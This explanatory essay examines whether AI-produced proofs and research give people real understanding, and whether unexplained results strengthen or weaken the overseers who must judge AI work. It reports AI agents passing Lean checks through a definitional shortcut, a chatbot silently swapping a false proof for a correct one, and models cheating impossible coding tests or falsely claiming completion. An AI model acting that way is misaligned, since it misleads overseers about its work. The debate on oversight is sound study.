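# Whether AI-produced research gives people understanding or only working results

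## What it means to understand a result rather than only possess it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write mathematical proofs, produce designs and programs, and devise methods for training other AI systems. People can often confirm that a result is right without being able to say why. These results include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics for more than a century. Researchers disagree about what people gain from such work. A cure is useful to a patient whether or not anybody can explain it. The value of unexplained results is harder to judge for overseers, the people who decide whether AI systems and their work should be relied on. Overseers will also have to judge later, more capable systems. Having many correct answers may prepare them for that, or may only make them more dependent on the systems that supplied the answers.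 Much of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means and how to tell whether somebody has it.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), Heidari and Mohseni, a machine-learning researcher and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, use a thought experiment to separate having a result from understanding it. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly and can supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. It never gives reasons, and people may be unable to work them out for themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think that most people would use the answers, and should. But in a world that relied on the oracle, nobody could explain why the vaccine works, and nobody could carry on if the oracle went away.

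When the vaccine arrives, it is a working result, meaning that it does what it is meant to do. Once a clinical trial has shown this by methods the scientific community accepts, it is also a verified result. It becomes an understood result only when members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. Medicine has long relied on results that were verified but not fully understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still use lithium without one.

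### Understanding as something people can do

The most workable definition of understanding is based on what it lets people do. People understand a result when they can explain why it holds, predict where it will fail, extend it to new cases and dispute it when something looks wrong. Those who understood the oracle's vaccine could say which mutation of the virus would probably defeat it, while everyone else would find out when patients fell ill.

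Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention requires a community to keep exercising the skills its work needs, so that it does not come to depend wholly on one AI system. Comprehension can exist without the other two. A doctor who has followed a clear AI-written account of why a drug works can repeat it to a colleague and may still have no way to tell that it is wrong. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to erode critical assessment and capability retention first, since comprehension often remains achievable, but they have no measurements to support this argument.

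No single person has to understand every part of a result. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, but they can ask the specialists and toolmakers who can. According to Heidari and Mohseni, a community understands a result when its members grasp it between them and can together check and contest it. They add that at least one member must grasp something for the group to understand anything, and that members must pass this ability on to new researchers, which an archive of correct findings does not do.

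The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, reaches a similar definition by considering mathematics. A teacher who is asked what it means that a student understands complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply correctly. Avigad takes this description literally and defines understanding a piece of mathematics as having the abilities that make reasoning with it possible. Checking steps is one of those abilities, but it is not enough, because mathematicians often feel that they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. They still want to see why the steps come in that order, well enough that they could have found the proof themselves.

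Avigad's example needs only school algebra. The number 5 is a sum of two squares (4 + 1) and so is 13 (9 + 4), and their product, 65, is one too (49 + 16). This always happens. One proof multiplies out the brackets and rearranges:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check the line, but it makes the fact look like a lucky accident. The other proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i is a square root of −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is a norm, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares. Both proofs establish the same statement, but the one through norms lets the reader go further. The same reasoning with a square root of −2 shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. It also hints at where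 the pattern fails, because it needs a number system whose norm is the right sum of squares, and none exists for three squares. For example, 3 and 5 are each a sum of three squares (1 + 1 + 1 and 4 + 1 + 0), but their product, 15, is not.

Avigad defines these abilities without regard to who or what has them, so a student, a community or a neural network might equally qualify. Heidari and Mohseni count only human understanding. They argue that science serves human ends, and that if only machines understood, people would control nature without grasping what they were doing. The philosopher Michael Stuart takes a narrower position in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025). He distinguishes grasping an explanation, grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, and pragmatic understanding, which consists in skill. Skill requires more than ability. A person with sharper eyesight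 sees more of an X-ray without understanding it any better, while a radiologist has learned to find tumours there and is answerable for having learned it. Stuart denies that any current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding, but he thinks people can gain it from AI tools they cannot explain, provided that their own skills grow through the use. So a laboratory that works with an opaque system may gain this kind of understanding as well as the system's outputs, even without an explanation and largely regardless of whether the system itself understands.

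Mathematicians usually trace the claim that research aims at human understanding to the topologist William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Thurston wrote that mathematical work succeeds if it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", and he rejected the picture of mathematics as a production line for theorems. As a comparison, he described newcomers to computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they did not want the list. He also listed seven ways to think of a derivative, including as a slope, a speed and the best straight-line approximation to a curve, and recalled that each had taken him time to absorb. He observed that the differences between them tend to vanish once somebody translates them into precise formal definitions.

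Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's essay, answered in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of his power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. *As Thurston Says*, a later critique of how writers on education use the essay, reviews evidence that mathematicians hold diverse and unstable opinions about their own practice. Thurston's statement is best read as a view about what mathematics ought to aim for, which many have since adopted.

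### Why being told is not enough

People can gain knowledge through testimony. If a reliable chemist tells a friend that a compound is poisonous, the friend now knows it. But the friend cannot tell from this whether a slightly different compound would be poisonous too, or what might serve as an antidote. Heidari and Mohseni draw on the standard philosophical point that understanding is an achievement requiring the inquirer's own grasp, so nobody can simply hand it over. A proof that is certified correct but contains no idea a person can follow is, for its readers, close to testimony from a reliable source.

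Science has always depended on trust, and some philosophers therefore hold that relying on AI is nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni mention Ortmann, who argues that such reliance requires only established reliability. They concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but reply that a human expert understands the matter and can be questioned and held to account by others. When no human understands an AI result, there is no such person, and the community lacks that understanding.

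An AI system can supply reasons along with its answer, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can reach genuine understanding with its help. But the reader still has to work to understand those reasons. Thurston wrote that passing understanding from one person to another is "hard and tricky" even among mathematicians, and he described colloquium audiences who get lost in the first five minutes and sit politely through the other fifty-five.

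### What a proof assistant checks

In mathematics, verification increasingly means using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, the system most often used in recent AI work, the user states a theorem and writes its proof as code. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns the code into a single object called the proof term, which a small trusted part of the program, the kernel, then checks. The kernel is small so that people can audit it. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. But the reader does not learn from this whether the formal statement means what it seems to mean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a definition that turned out to contain only the zero function, and that a group of AI agents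 got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. The reader also does not learn why the theorem is true, which idea is central to the proof, or where else that idea might work.

Lean's acceptance of a formal proof also doesn't show that the ordinary-language proof, which people will read, is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT-6 a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were non-negative, though the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot silently corrected the factors and returned a different proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who read the original proof and heard that Lean had accepted the translation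 could have believed a true theorem for a false reason. The example is simple, but it shows that an explanation attached to a verified result may not have been checked itself.

### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians faced the gap between verifying a proof and understanding it half a century ago. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. Francis Guthrie proposed it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it took about a decade for anyone to find the error. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer for work that no person could do by hand.

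The argument supposes that some map needs five colours and takes the smallest such map. A count of regions, borders and corners shows that regions have slightly fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one has five or fewer. If that region has three or fewer, it can be shrunk away. The smaller map needs only four colours, and when the region is put back, a colour is free for it. Kempe dealt with four neighbours by swapping two colours along a chain of regions, and believed that a similar method worked for five. It fails there because one swap can interfere with the next. Appel and Haken turned to larger patches of regions. They compiled a list of patches, at least one of which must appear in the smallest five-colour map. A computer then checked that any map containing one of these patches could be shrunk to a smaller map, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map would give one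 for the original. The smallest five-colour map therefore cannot exist, so no map needs five colours. The first list had 1,834 patches, and the checking took over a thousand hours.

Georges Gonthier (2008), in *Formal Proof*, argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem still had a problem, because nobody could check the code by reading it and running it again would not reveal a programmer's mistake. In 2000 Gonthier, a Microsoft researcher, set out to prove part of the code correct for a shorter version of the proof, with 633 patches. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do. The only way to settle this was to formalise the entire proof in the proof assistant Coq, which he and his collaborators did in 2005.

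The computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem did not bring full understanding. Thurston thought that the original controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness and reflected a continuing desire for a proof that people could understand. Robin Thomas, who co-wrote the shorter proof, called the theorem "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998). A proof from March 2026 gives a faster way to colour maps but still needs a computer to check 8,202 patches. Mathematicians can explain why a finite check settles a question about infinitely many maps, and they have extended the method several times. But they cannot explain, beyond the check itself, why every patch on the list passes. Heidari and Mohseni attribute the eventual acceptance of Appel and Haken's proof partly to the fact that humans designed the strategy and could understand both it and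 the program. They warn that an AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that any human has understood, which would leave its readers worse off than Appel and Haken's were.

Formalising a proof can teach people something. Gonthier's team had to make every logical step explicit, and in doing so found a new, more symmetrical way to describe maps. He came to think of formal proof as a tool that "compels us to understand why a proof works". But his team did that work by hand, and using an AI system to do it removes much of the compulsion. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), an account by mathematicians who used AI to formalise their own results, still says that the process can improve understanding. Their testimony is worth something, but they are enthusiastic participants, and it is hard to separate the effect of the formalising from that of months spent thinking about the same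 problem.

### From a solved problem to a settled theory

Between a correct proof and a community that understands it lies a good deal of labour. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay from August based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, divides the way into five stages:

1. **Generation:** someone or something produces a proof.
2. **Verification:** people or a proof assistant establish that it is correct.
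3. **Exposition:** a write-up makes the argument clear to other mathematicians.
4. **Acceptance:** the community digests the result, values it and builds it into its own work.
5. **Canonicalization:** the result enters textbooks and reference works, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao arrives at the list by trying to state what mathematicians want from problem solving and finding that each attempt leaves something out. A goal of solving as many problems as possible would reward wrong solutions. Requiring verified solutions would still allow a long, correct proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI system. Tao treats this as a real problem. The Erdős problems database, an online collection of open questions, holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and in several cases the people who submitted them said they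 were not qualified to check them.

AI has greatly accelerated generation and verification in many cases. In Tao's judgement, its record on exposition is mixed, since AI-written mathematics tends to dwell on trivialities and rush past the new idea. Better writing might not fully fix this, because a human author's awkward remark or unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies, and a text polished until every step looks equally easy loses that signal. Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers in frustration. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) uses the word "odorless" for the extreme case, proofs that resemble good human writing and pass formal checks but yield little insight.

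The later stages are slow because people have to do them, and people come to understand the result by doing them. One of the mathematicians behind *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* found a new mechanism in the group's existing proof while preparing a talk about it. This work of turning a verified result into one that people understand and use is usually called digestion. Tao expects "proof indigestion" at every stage if proofs arrive faster than people can digest them. He would treat a formally verified proof that no human can explain as incomplete. His scheme comes from mathematics, where verification can be close to conclusive. It fits the four colour theorem rather well, since mathematicians have verified and accepted the theorem but many are still waiting for the right proof.

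### Why asking people is a poor test

People are bad judges of whether they understand a result. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) use the term "illusions of understanding" for the errors people make when they hold false beliefs about their own understanding. The best-studied of these is the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. Messeri and Crockett imagine a scientist whose AI model predicts a phenomenon with 97 per cent accuracy and who mistakes that accuracy for insight into the phenomenon. A very accurate model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data.

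Messeri and Crockett review experiments suggesting that people rely on what others in their community know and easily mistake it for their own knowledge. When online participants learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well, they rated their own understanding of it higher, though they had received no new information about the phenomenon itself. People who search the internet for explanations afterwards overestimate what they themselves know. Some explanations, particularly reductive and quantitative ones, also give people a stronger feeling of understanding, which is not always accurate. Messeri and Crockett apply these findings to scientists who use AI tools. Much of the evidence comes from online participants and students, so the effect could be smaller for specialists working in a field they have long known, and Messeri and Crockett consider the risk lower there.

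A researcher's statement that an AI system's explanation "made sense" is weak evidence that the researcher understood it, and a fluent explanation may make that evidence even weaker. Defining understanding by abilities suggests better tests, such as asking the person to explain the result to a sceptic, predict where it will fail, apply it to a case the AI system did not cover, or find a planted error. It also matters whether the person has AI help while answering. Messeri and Crockett cite a finding that students who answered test questions with AI assistance then overestimated how much they knew.

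## Arguments about whether unexplained results make overseers stronger or more dependent

Unexplained results can improve overseers' aided judgement of AI work while weakening their unaided judgement. Aided judgement is how well they do when AI systems also look for flaws, summarise the work or argue about it in front of them. Unaided judgement is how well they do with only their own knowledge, their colleagues and ordinary tools. If a laboratory receives a hundred working but unexplained programs for finding errors, its staff will probably catch more errors next year than this year, but they may also become worse at catching them without AI help. Those who say that overseers have grown stronger and those who say that they have grown more dependent could then both be right.

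Aided judgement decides how well overseers do from day to day, but unaided judgement matters because somebody has to check the help. Heidari and Mohseni make this argument while assuming that AI systems are more accurate than human researchers. They point out that accuracy so far does not guarantee accuracy in a new field or show that a system pursues human ends. Confirming either requires a check that does not rest wholly on the systems under examination, and until such a check exists, people who understand the work have to provide it. Overseers need only enough skill to tell whether the help is any good, which may be much less than they would need to do the work themselves. Much of the disagreement is about how much less skill checking requires.

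### Instruments and safety arguments

The effect of an unexplained result also depends on what overseers want to do with it. Suppose an AI system writes a program that detects lies in other systems' answers, and nobody can explain how it works. Researchers can run the detector on 1,000 answers they already know to be honest or dishonest, then count the lies it misses and the honest answers it flags. Once they know its error rates, an overseer can use the detector without being able to explain it. Similarly, even the strongest chess grandmasters cannot always say why an engine prefers one move to another, but, as the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot observes in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), they trust the move because the engine wins.

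A safety argument reasons from evidence to the conclusion that a particular AI system will not cause serious harm. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), explains that developers cannot safely test a powerful system in situations where it could do great damage. Nobody can therefore calibrate the argument on many known cases, and developers have to infer the system's behaviour from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. An overseer who cannot follow the inference learns only that a person or an AI system believes the conclusion.

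An unexplained instrument makes overseers stronger only while somebody can judge whether it still works on the systems they use it on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Anyone can check the two prime factors of a large number by multiplying them, wherever they came from. A buyer who tests a solar cell also assumes that an ordinary company made it, since a vastly more intelligent maker might build one that passed every test and still did not work as intended. The lie detector is more like the solar cell. Its error rates were measured on lies told by existing systems, and a newer system may lie differently, so somebody has to assess whether a result of no lies means the new system is honest.

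### The case that working results are enough

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), the researcher Jan Leike argued that people need not solve the whole problem themselves. They could build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up the research, use its results to align a stronger system, and repeat the process. The plan assumed that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Leike was still optimistic in January 2026, when he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

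Critics attacked the premise in the discussion that followed the 2022 proposal. They argued that if developers select the proposals that look best to a human reviewer, they also select proposals that fool the reviewer. One commenter used invented numbers to illustrate this, supposing that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals and that only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would succeed about once in 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) attempts. Selecting harder for texts that look promising would not help, because all of them already do.

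Another participant replied that the same calculation would also count against human proposals, since most of the persuasive texts a person could write are wrong. People do better than chance because they are trying to be right, not just to persuade. A critic answered that human authors can observe their own reasoning and show it to others, whereas an AI system might find it easier to fake a line of reasoning that people can follow than to reason that way. The dispute therefore shifted from the proposals to what reviewers can know about how a system arrived at them.

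Leike then separated two versions of the premise. The stronger version is that people without AI help can tell good proposals from bad, or at least never accept a bad one. (Rejecting some good ones matters less, because a machine can produce more.) Leike thought the stronger version unlikely to hold. The weaker version is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and he was optimistic about that. The plan has therefore relied on AI-assisted judgement almost from the start.

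Carlsmith's essay gives a more detailed defence by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. In some research, people track a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on tests. In ordinary science the questions are vaguer, but scientists keep correcting their answers with experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of eventually agreeing. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, people can only think and argue, and their record of agreeing is much weaker. Relativity, though a deep idea, is not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

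Carlsmith groups much of alignment research with ordinary science and thinks it has some advantages over biology, since researchers can freely inspect and alter a model and run experiments at computer speed. AI systems could do much of this work while people checked the results. Some already do, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found a training method that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

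Carlsmith next proposes using research that people can check to improve their judgement of research they cannot. Developers could withhold recent string theory results from a system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who could not judge such work directly, reach the same results with the system's help. They could also write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who miss the flaws, and test which kinds of AI assistance help them find the flaws. Researchers could then measure and improve aided judgement without first understanding everything the AI system knows. But Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate a new string theory result, even while listening to AI systems debate it, and says that string theorists might be in the same position with superhuman work. His more modest first target is AI systems that do alignment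 research as well as the best human experts.

Some people believe that nobody can align a superintelligence without understanding it extremely well. Carlsmith agrees that the builders will probably need deep understanding, but says that they need not be human by then. He also asks how much of the research behind rockets and nuclear reactors could be checked by neither experiment nor formal methods. He does "worry a bit" that delegating safety work could loosen people's grip on the world even if the AI systems behave as intended, but he expects the direct safety benefits to be worth it. This answer assumes that the systems behave broadly as intended, which is part of what overseers have to establish. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case, meaning a safety argument set out in full, is at least partly conceptual, because somebody must combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.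 His argument is therefore much stronger for instruments and experiments than for the final decision to release a system.

Joshua Clymer addresses that kind of judgement in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). He proposes rewarding AI agents for the way they form beliefs, so that they do not just learn to repeat their graders' opinions. The graders would score how well an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. Clymer compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who help a stone along but do not put it on the target. To test the method, developers could withhold everything written after 2020 from the agents and see whether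 they forecast later events or rediscover later results. Clymer argues that developers should defer to the agents if they reach better conclusions than people would.

Clymer concedes that the plan fails if the agents already care mainly about approval or are working towards goals of their own. One commenter added that AI work can contain errors so subtle that people struggle to tell it from good work, which makes grading hard even without cheating. If everything went well, Clymer's plan would give overseers excellent advice but would not by itself improve their ability to judge that advice.

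### The case that overseers become more dependent

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, is pessimistic about people's ability to check claims about alignment. He says the field's followers argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and could not work out who was right even though both men were honest. Yudkowsky asks how the same people will verify such claims from "aliens who are possibly lying".

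John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how this could go wrong, even with an honest machine. It starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client knows too little to see that the request makes no sense, and so could not recognise a good answer. In Wentworth's alignment example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer, but nobody has noticed that the most likely text has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

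In this story the instrument works perfectly and people misunderstand what its reading means. Trial and error does not help them, because people who do not notice a failure have no reason to change anything. Wentworth concludes that making the AI system more expert does not remove the main obstacle, the client's ignorance. He thinks partial knowledge helps roughly in proportion to how much the client knows. The boss in the story would only need to have thought about ways of failing other than deception, without being a great alignment researcher.

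A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that people can understand an idea more easily than they can invent it, so they can learn from experts. Otherwise, a person who solved the alignment problem would be unable to convince anybody. An example from cryptography, raised in the discussion of Leike's proposal, suggests how both sides could be right. One participant found it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Another answered that most of the effort had gone into learning what a good cipher must withstand. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, might have taken a tenth as much work as discovering the attacks it had to resist. Checking becomes easy after a field has learned how to check, and Wentworth fears that people will hand over alignment research before they have learned this.

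Researchers could test how far today's overseers resemble the client. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* (2026), a blog post, proposes secretly giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs to see whether they catch the flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to expect them to find subtler ones. The post concedes that the research plan mostly does not work in its current form.

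### Why experiments do not remove the need for understanding

Researchers who work on safety cases have argued that testing an AI-made alignment method, instead of judging the reasoning behind it, saves overseers less thinking than it seems to. They compare several levels of automation. At the lowest, people write the method themselves. At the next, an AI system writes it and people check it with experiments they designed. Above that, people also check the AI system's own arguments and the new kinds of experiment it invents. At the highest, people rely on the system's own assessment of whether it is right.

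At the second of these levels, people need more than test results, although the level is attractive because they seem to need nothing else. The AI system has searched for methods that pass the tests, so overseers need a reason to believe that a method found this way is safe. If developers say that the tests are trustworthy because the system has had little opportunity to exploit their weaknesses, they have to explain how much opportunity would be too much. That explanation amounts to an alignment argument of the kind they would need for a method written by people, and it deserves the same scrutiny. In this sense the automated scheme "collapses" into a human-written one, because people still have to supply the understanding that justifies relying on the AI system's work, even though the system does most of that work.

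The researchers who make this argument do not think the collapse is necessarily bad, because the scheme could still be much faster. The argument that overseers need might also be simple, and one good argument could cover thousands of results. People would then have to understand why the checking procedure works, but not every method that passes it. If they cannot find such an argument, they face Wentworth's problem of having to evaluate the system's reasoning themselves.

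Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of evaluation could fail even if no AI system is scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another. People make mistakes on these tasks too, but the paper gives several reasons why mistakes by AI systems may be harder to find:

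- Developers train the systems to win human approval. This tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones that they miss.
- The errors may not look like human errors. An AI agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for, which few human researchers would do.
- An argument may depend on concepts that people do not have.
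- There may simply be too much work for reviewers to read carefully.

The paper cites mistakes by two models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. These errors are easy to catch, but the paper presents them as a warning about harder tasks, where nobody can yet count the errors that reviewers miss. The claim that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones is therefore a prediction, although the reasons for it are plausible.

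Science usually recovers from errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that a medium called the ether carried light, and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues do not think alignment can rely on this process, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

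### When several checks fail together

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of studies even if each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which gives evidence that a new system is not scheming. Ten independent papers would be very reassuring. But if all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, and the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could fail at once. Papers from copies of one AI system may share more such assumptions than papers from ten human groups, because the copies have the same training and weights.

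Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 per cent of the errors in a body of research. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10 per cent of what the first missed, so together they miss 1 per cent, or 10 errors out of 1,000. If the checkers resemble each other, so that the second misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, together they miss 6 per cent, or 60 errors out of 1,000. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this difference, because each still misses 10 per cent overall. To detect it, overseers have to plant errors and see which ones both checkers miss, or use a checker that works differently, such as a person with enough unaided skill.

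The calculation can also support using AI help. If a human team and an AI checker make very different mistakes, together they would miss fewer errors than either would alone. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people also share blind spots. A second human reviewer trained in the same tradition may therefore add less than an AI system would. The benefit depends on how different the checkers are, and overseers who come to rely on AI systems to tell them what to look for lose some of that difference.

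Carlsmith replies that problems of this kind also slow the automation of medicine, engineering and AI development itself, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve them, and some of the solutions should carry over to alignment. He finds this only partly reassuring, because a company can usually repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case to release a dangerous system.

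### How skill could decline

All of these arguments treat the overseers' ability as fixed, but Jeannot expects it to fall. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may decide to hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output would rise at first, but later fewer people would have the expertise to evaluate and correct the AI systems. Scientists might eventually need AI systems to explain theories as well as produce them, and Jeannot sees "no obvious exit" from that dependency. Jeannot describes this risk but doesn't measure it, and the evidence on skill loss comes from other work. A toy model shows what the argument depends on.

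Let *h* be the overseers' unaided skill, starting at 1. In each round of research they lose a fraction *d* of it through lack of practice, and regain some by digesting results. If they digest a share *s* of the results, and digesting all of them would add *g*, then

h(next) = (1 − d)h + gs

Suppose overseers start with a skill of 1, lose a fraction d = 0.1 of their skill each round, and gain g = 0.15 if they digest all of that round's results. Both rates are invented. If the overseers digest a fifth of the results, their skill after one round is 0.9 + 0.03 = 0.93, and it continues to fall toward 0.3. If they digest a share s, their skill settles at gs/d, which is 1.5s at these rates.

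| Share of results digested | Skill after ten rounds | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.13 | 1.20 |

The working results could be equally good in all three rows. The overseers' skill depends on what share of the results they digest, and in this example they have to digest two-thirds to keep the skill they started with.

The same model can include aided judgement. Suppose that AI help adds 0.1 to the overseers' judgement in the first round and another 0.1 in every later round. After ten rounds, the overseers who digested only a fifth of the results score 1.54 with help, well above where they began, but 0.54 without it. They would see their performance improve every year and might notice the decline in their own judgement only if the help disappeared or became unreliable.

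An obvious weakness of the model is that skill depends on the share of results people digest, although people presumably learn from the number they digest. If overseers digest eight results a year and AI output grows from ten results to forty, the share falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but the overseers get the same amount of practice. The share is the better measure if skill means being able to judge whatever the newest systems produce, because that task grows with the output, but the number is better if skill means general scientific competence. The model also simply adds AI help to people's own skill, although people with little skill may use the help badly.

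### Trust in experts, lost skills and the cost of waiting

Heidari and Mohseni answer three common, general objections to the worry about dependence. Their replies concern science as a whole, and some work better than others for overseers.

One objection is that scientists have always trusted experts whose work they could not follow. Heidari and Mohseni reply that colleagues can question a human expert, that current AI systems stake no reputation on their claims, and that the scientific community cannot sanction these systems as it does its members. A defender of AI could say that a chatbot will answer more questions, more patiently, than any professor. But the person asking still has to recognise a bad answer, which is easier with some knowledge of the subject. Trusting an instrument with a long record of success is much like trusting a good laboratory, but no such record exists for arguments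 that a new kind of system is safe. Heidari and Mohseni allow that future AI systems might become accountable members of the scientific community. Even then, they would want human checks for as long as nobody could independently confirm the systems' reliability and aims.

The second objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers now compute by hand what their statistical software computes, and science has not suffered much. Heidari and Mohseni reply that specialists or toolmakers usually kept the understanding, and that older tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI systems can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would expose their errors. The first difference depends on how people organise their work, and they could again keep specialists who understand what the machines do. The second is more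 worrying for overseers, since judging the results is their job. Heidari and Mohseni propose judging a practice by whether it moves the community towards or away from being able to explain, contest and correct what it relies on.

The third objection is that if AI-driven research could cure a disease years sooner, more people would die if we insisted that people lead the work and understand it. Heidari and Mohseni answer that their framework would let doctors use a treatment that had passed clinical trials while researchers worked out why it succeeded. In exceptional emergencies they would even let the research itself skip the work of understanding, provided that the people affected or their legitimate representatives decide on this democratically, that the decision is public, and that researchers return to the results later. They also argue that people who use what nobody understands lose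 some of their ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. They admit that a tradeoff remains, because money and time spent explaining results that already work cannot go to finding new ones.

Overseers could find it very hard to keep up with AI-produced results. Carlsmith expects that if AI systems greatly accelerate AI development while safety work waits for slow and scarce human researchers, the humans will not have enough time. In the toy model, people kept their skill constant by digesting two-thirds of the results, which could be far more than overseers can manage if results arrive in great numbers. But the bargain that Heidari and Mohseni offer medicine is hard to extend to safety arguments. Doctors can learn from a clinical trial whether a treatment works before they give it to everybody, so the explanation can wait. Nobody has run a comparable trial on a system more capable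 than any before it, and the overseers' understanding of the safety argument may be the main check available when they have to decide. Carlsmith wants automated alignment research to go ahead but says developers should also limit the pace of AI development, because even a large workforce of AI researchers would need time to do the work.

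## Case reports from mathematics, where some AI proofs were understood and others were not

Mathematicians have an easier job than the people who must judge AI systems. A proof assistant can usually settle whether a result is right, which leaves mathematicians free to work out why. If they cannot keep up with AI-produced results, people in other fields will probably find it harder. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems, and people have explained some of the solutions much better than others. For one problem, nine mathematicians wrote out an argument that a graduate student could follow. The original proof for another is about 17 million lines of code, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second.

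### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found an arrangement that gives more pairs than any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of n.

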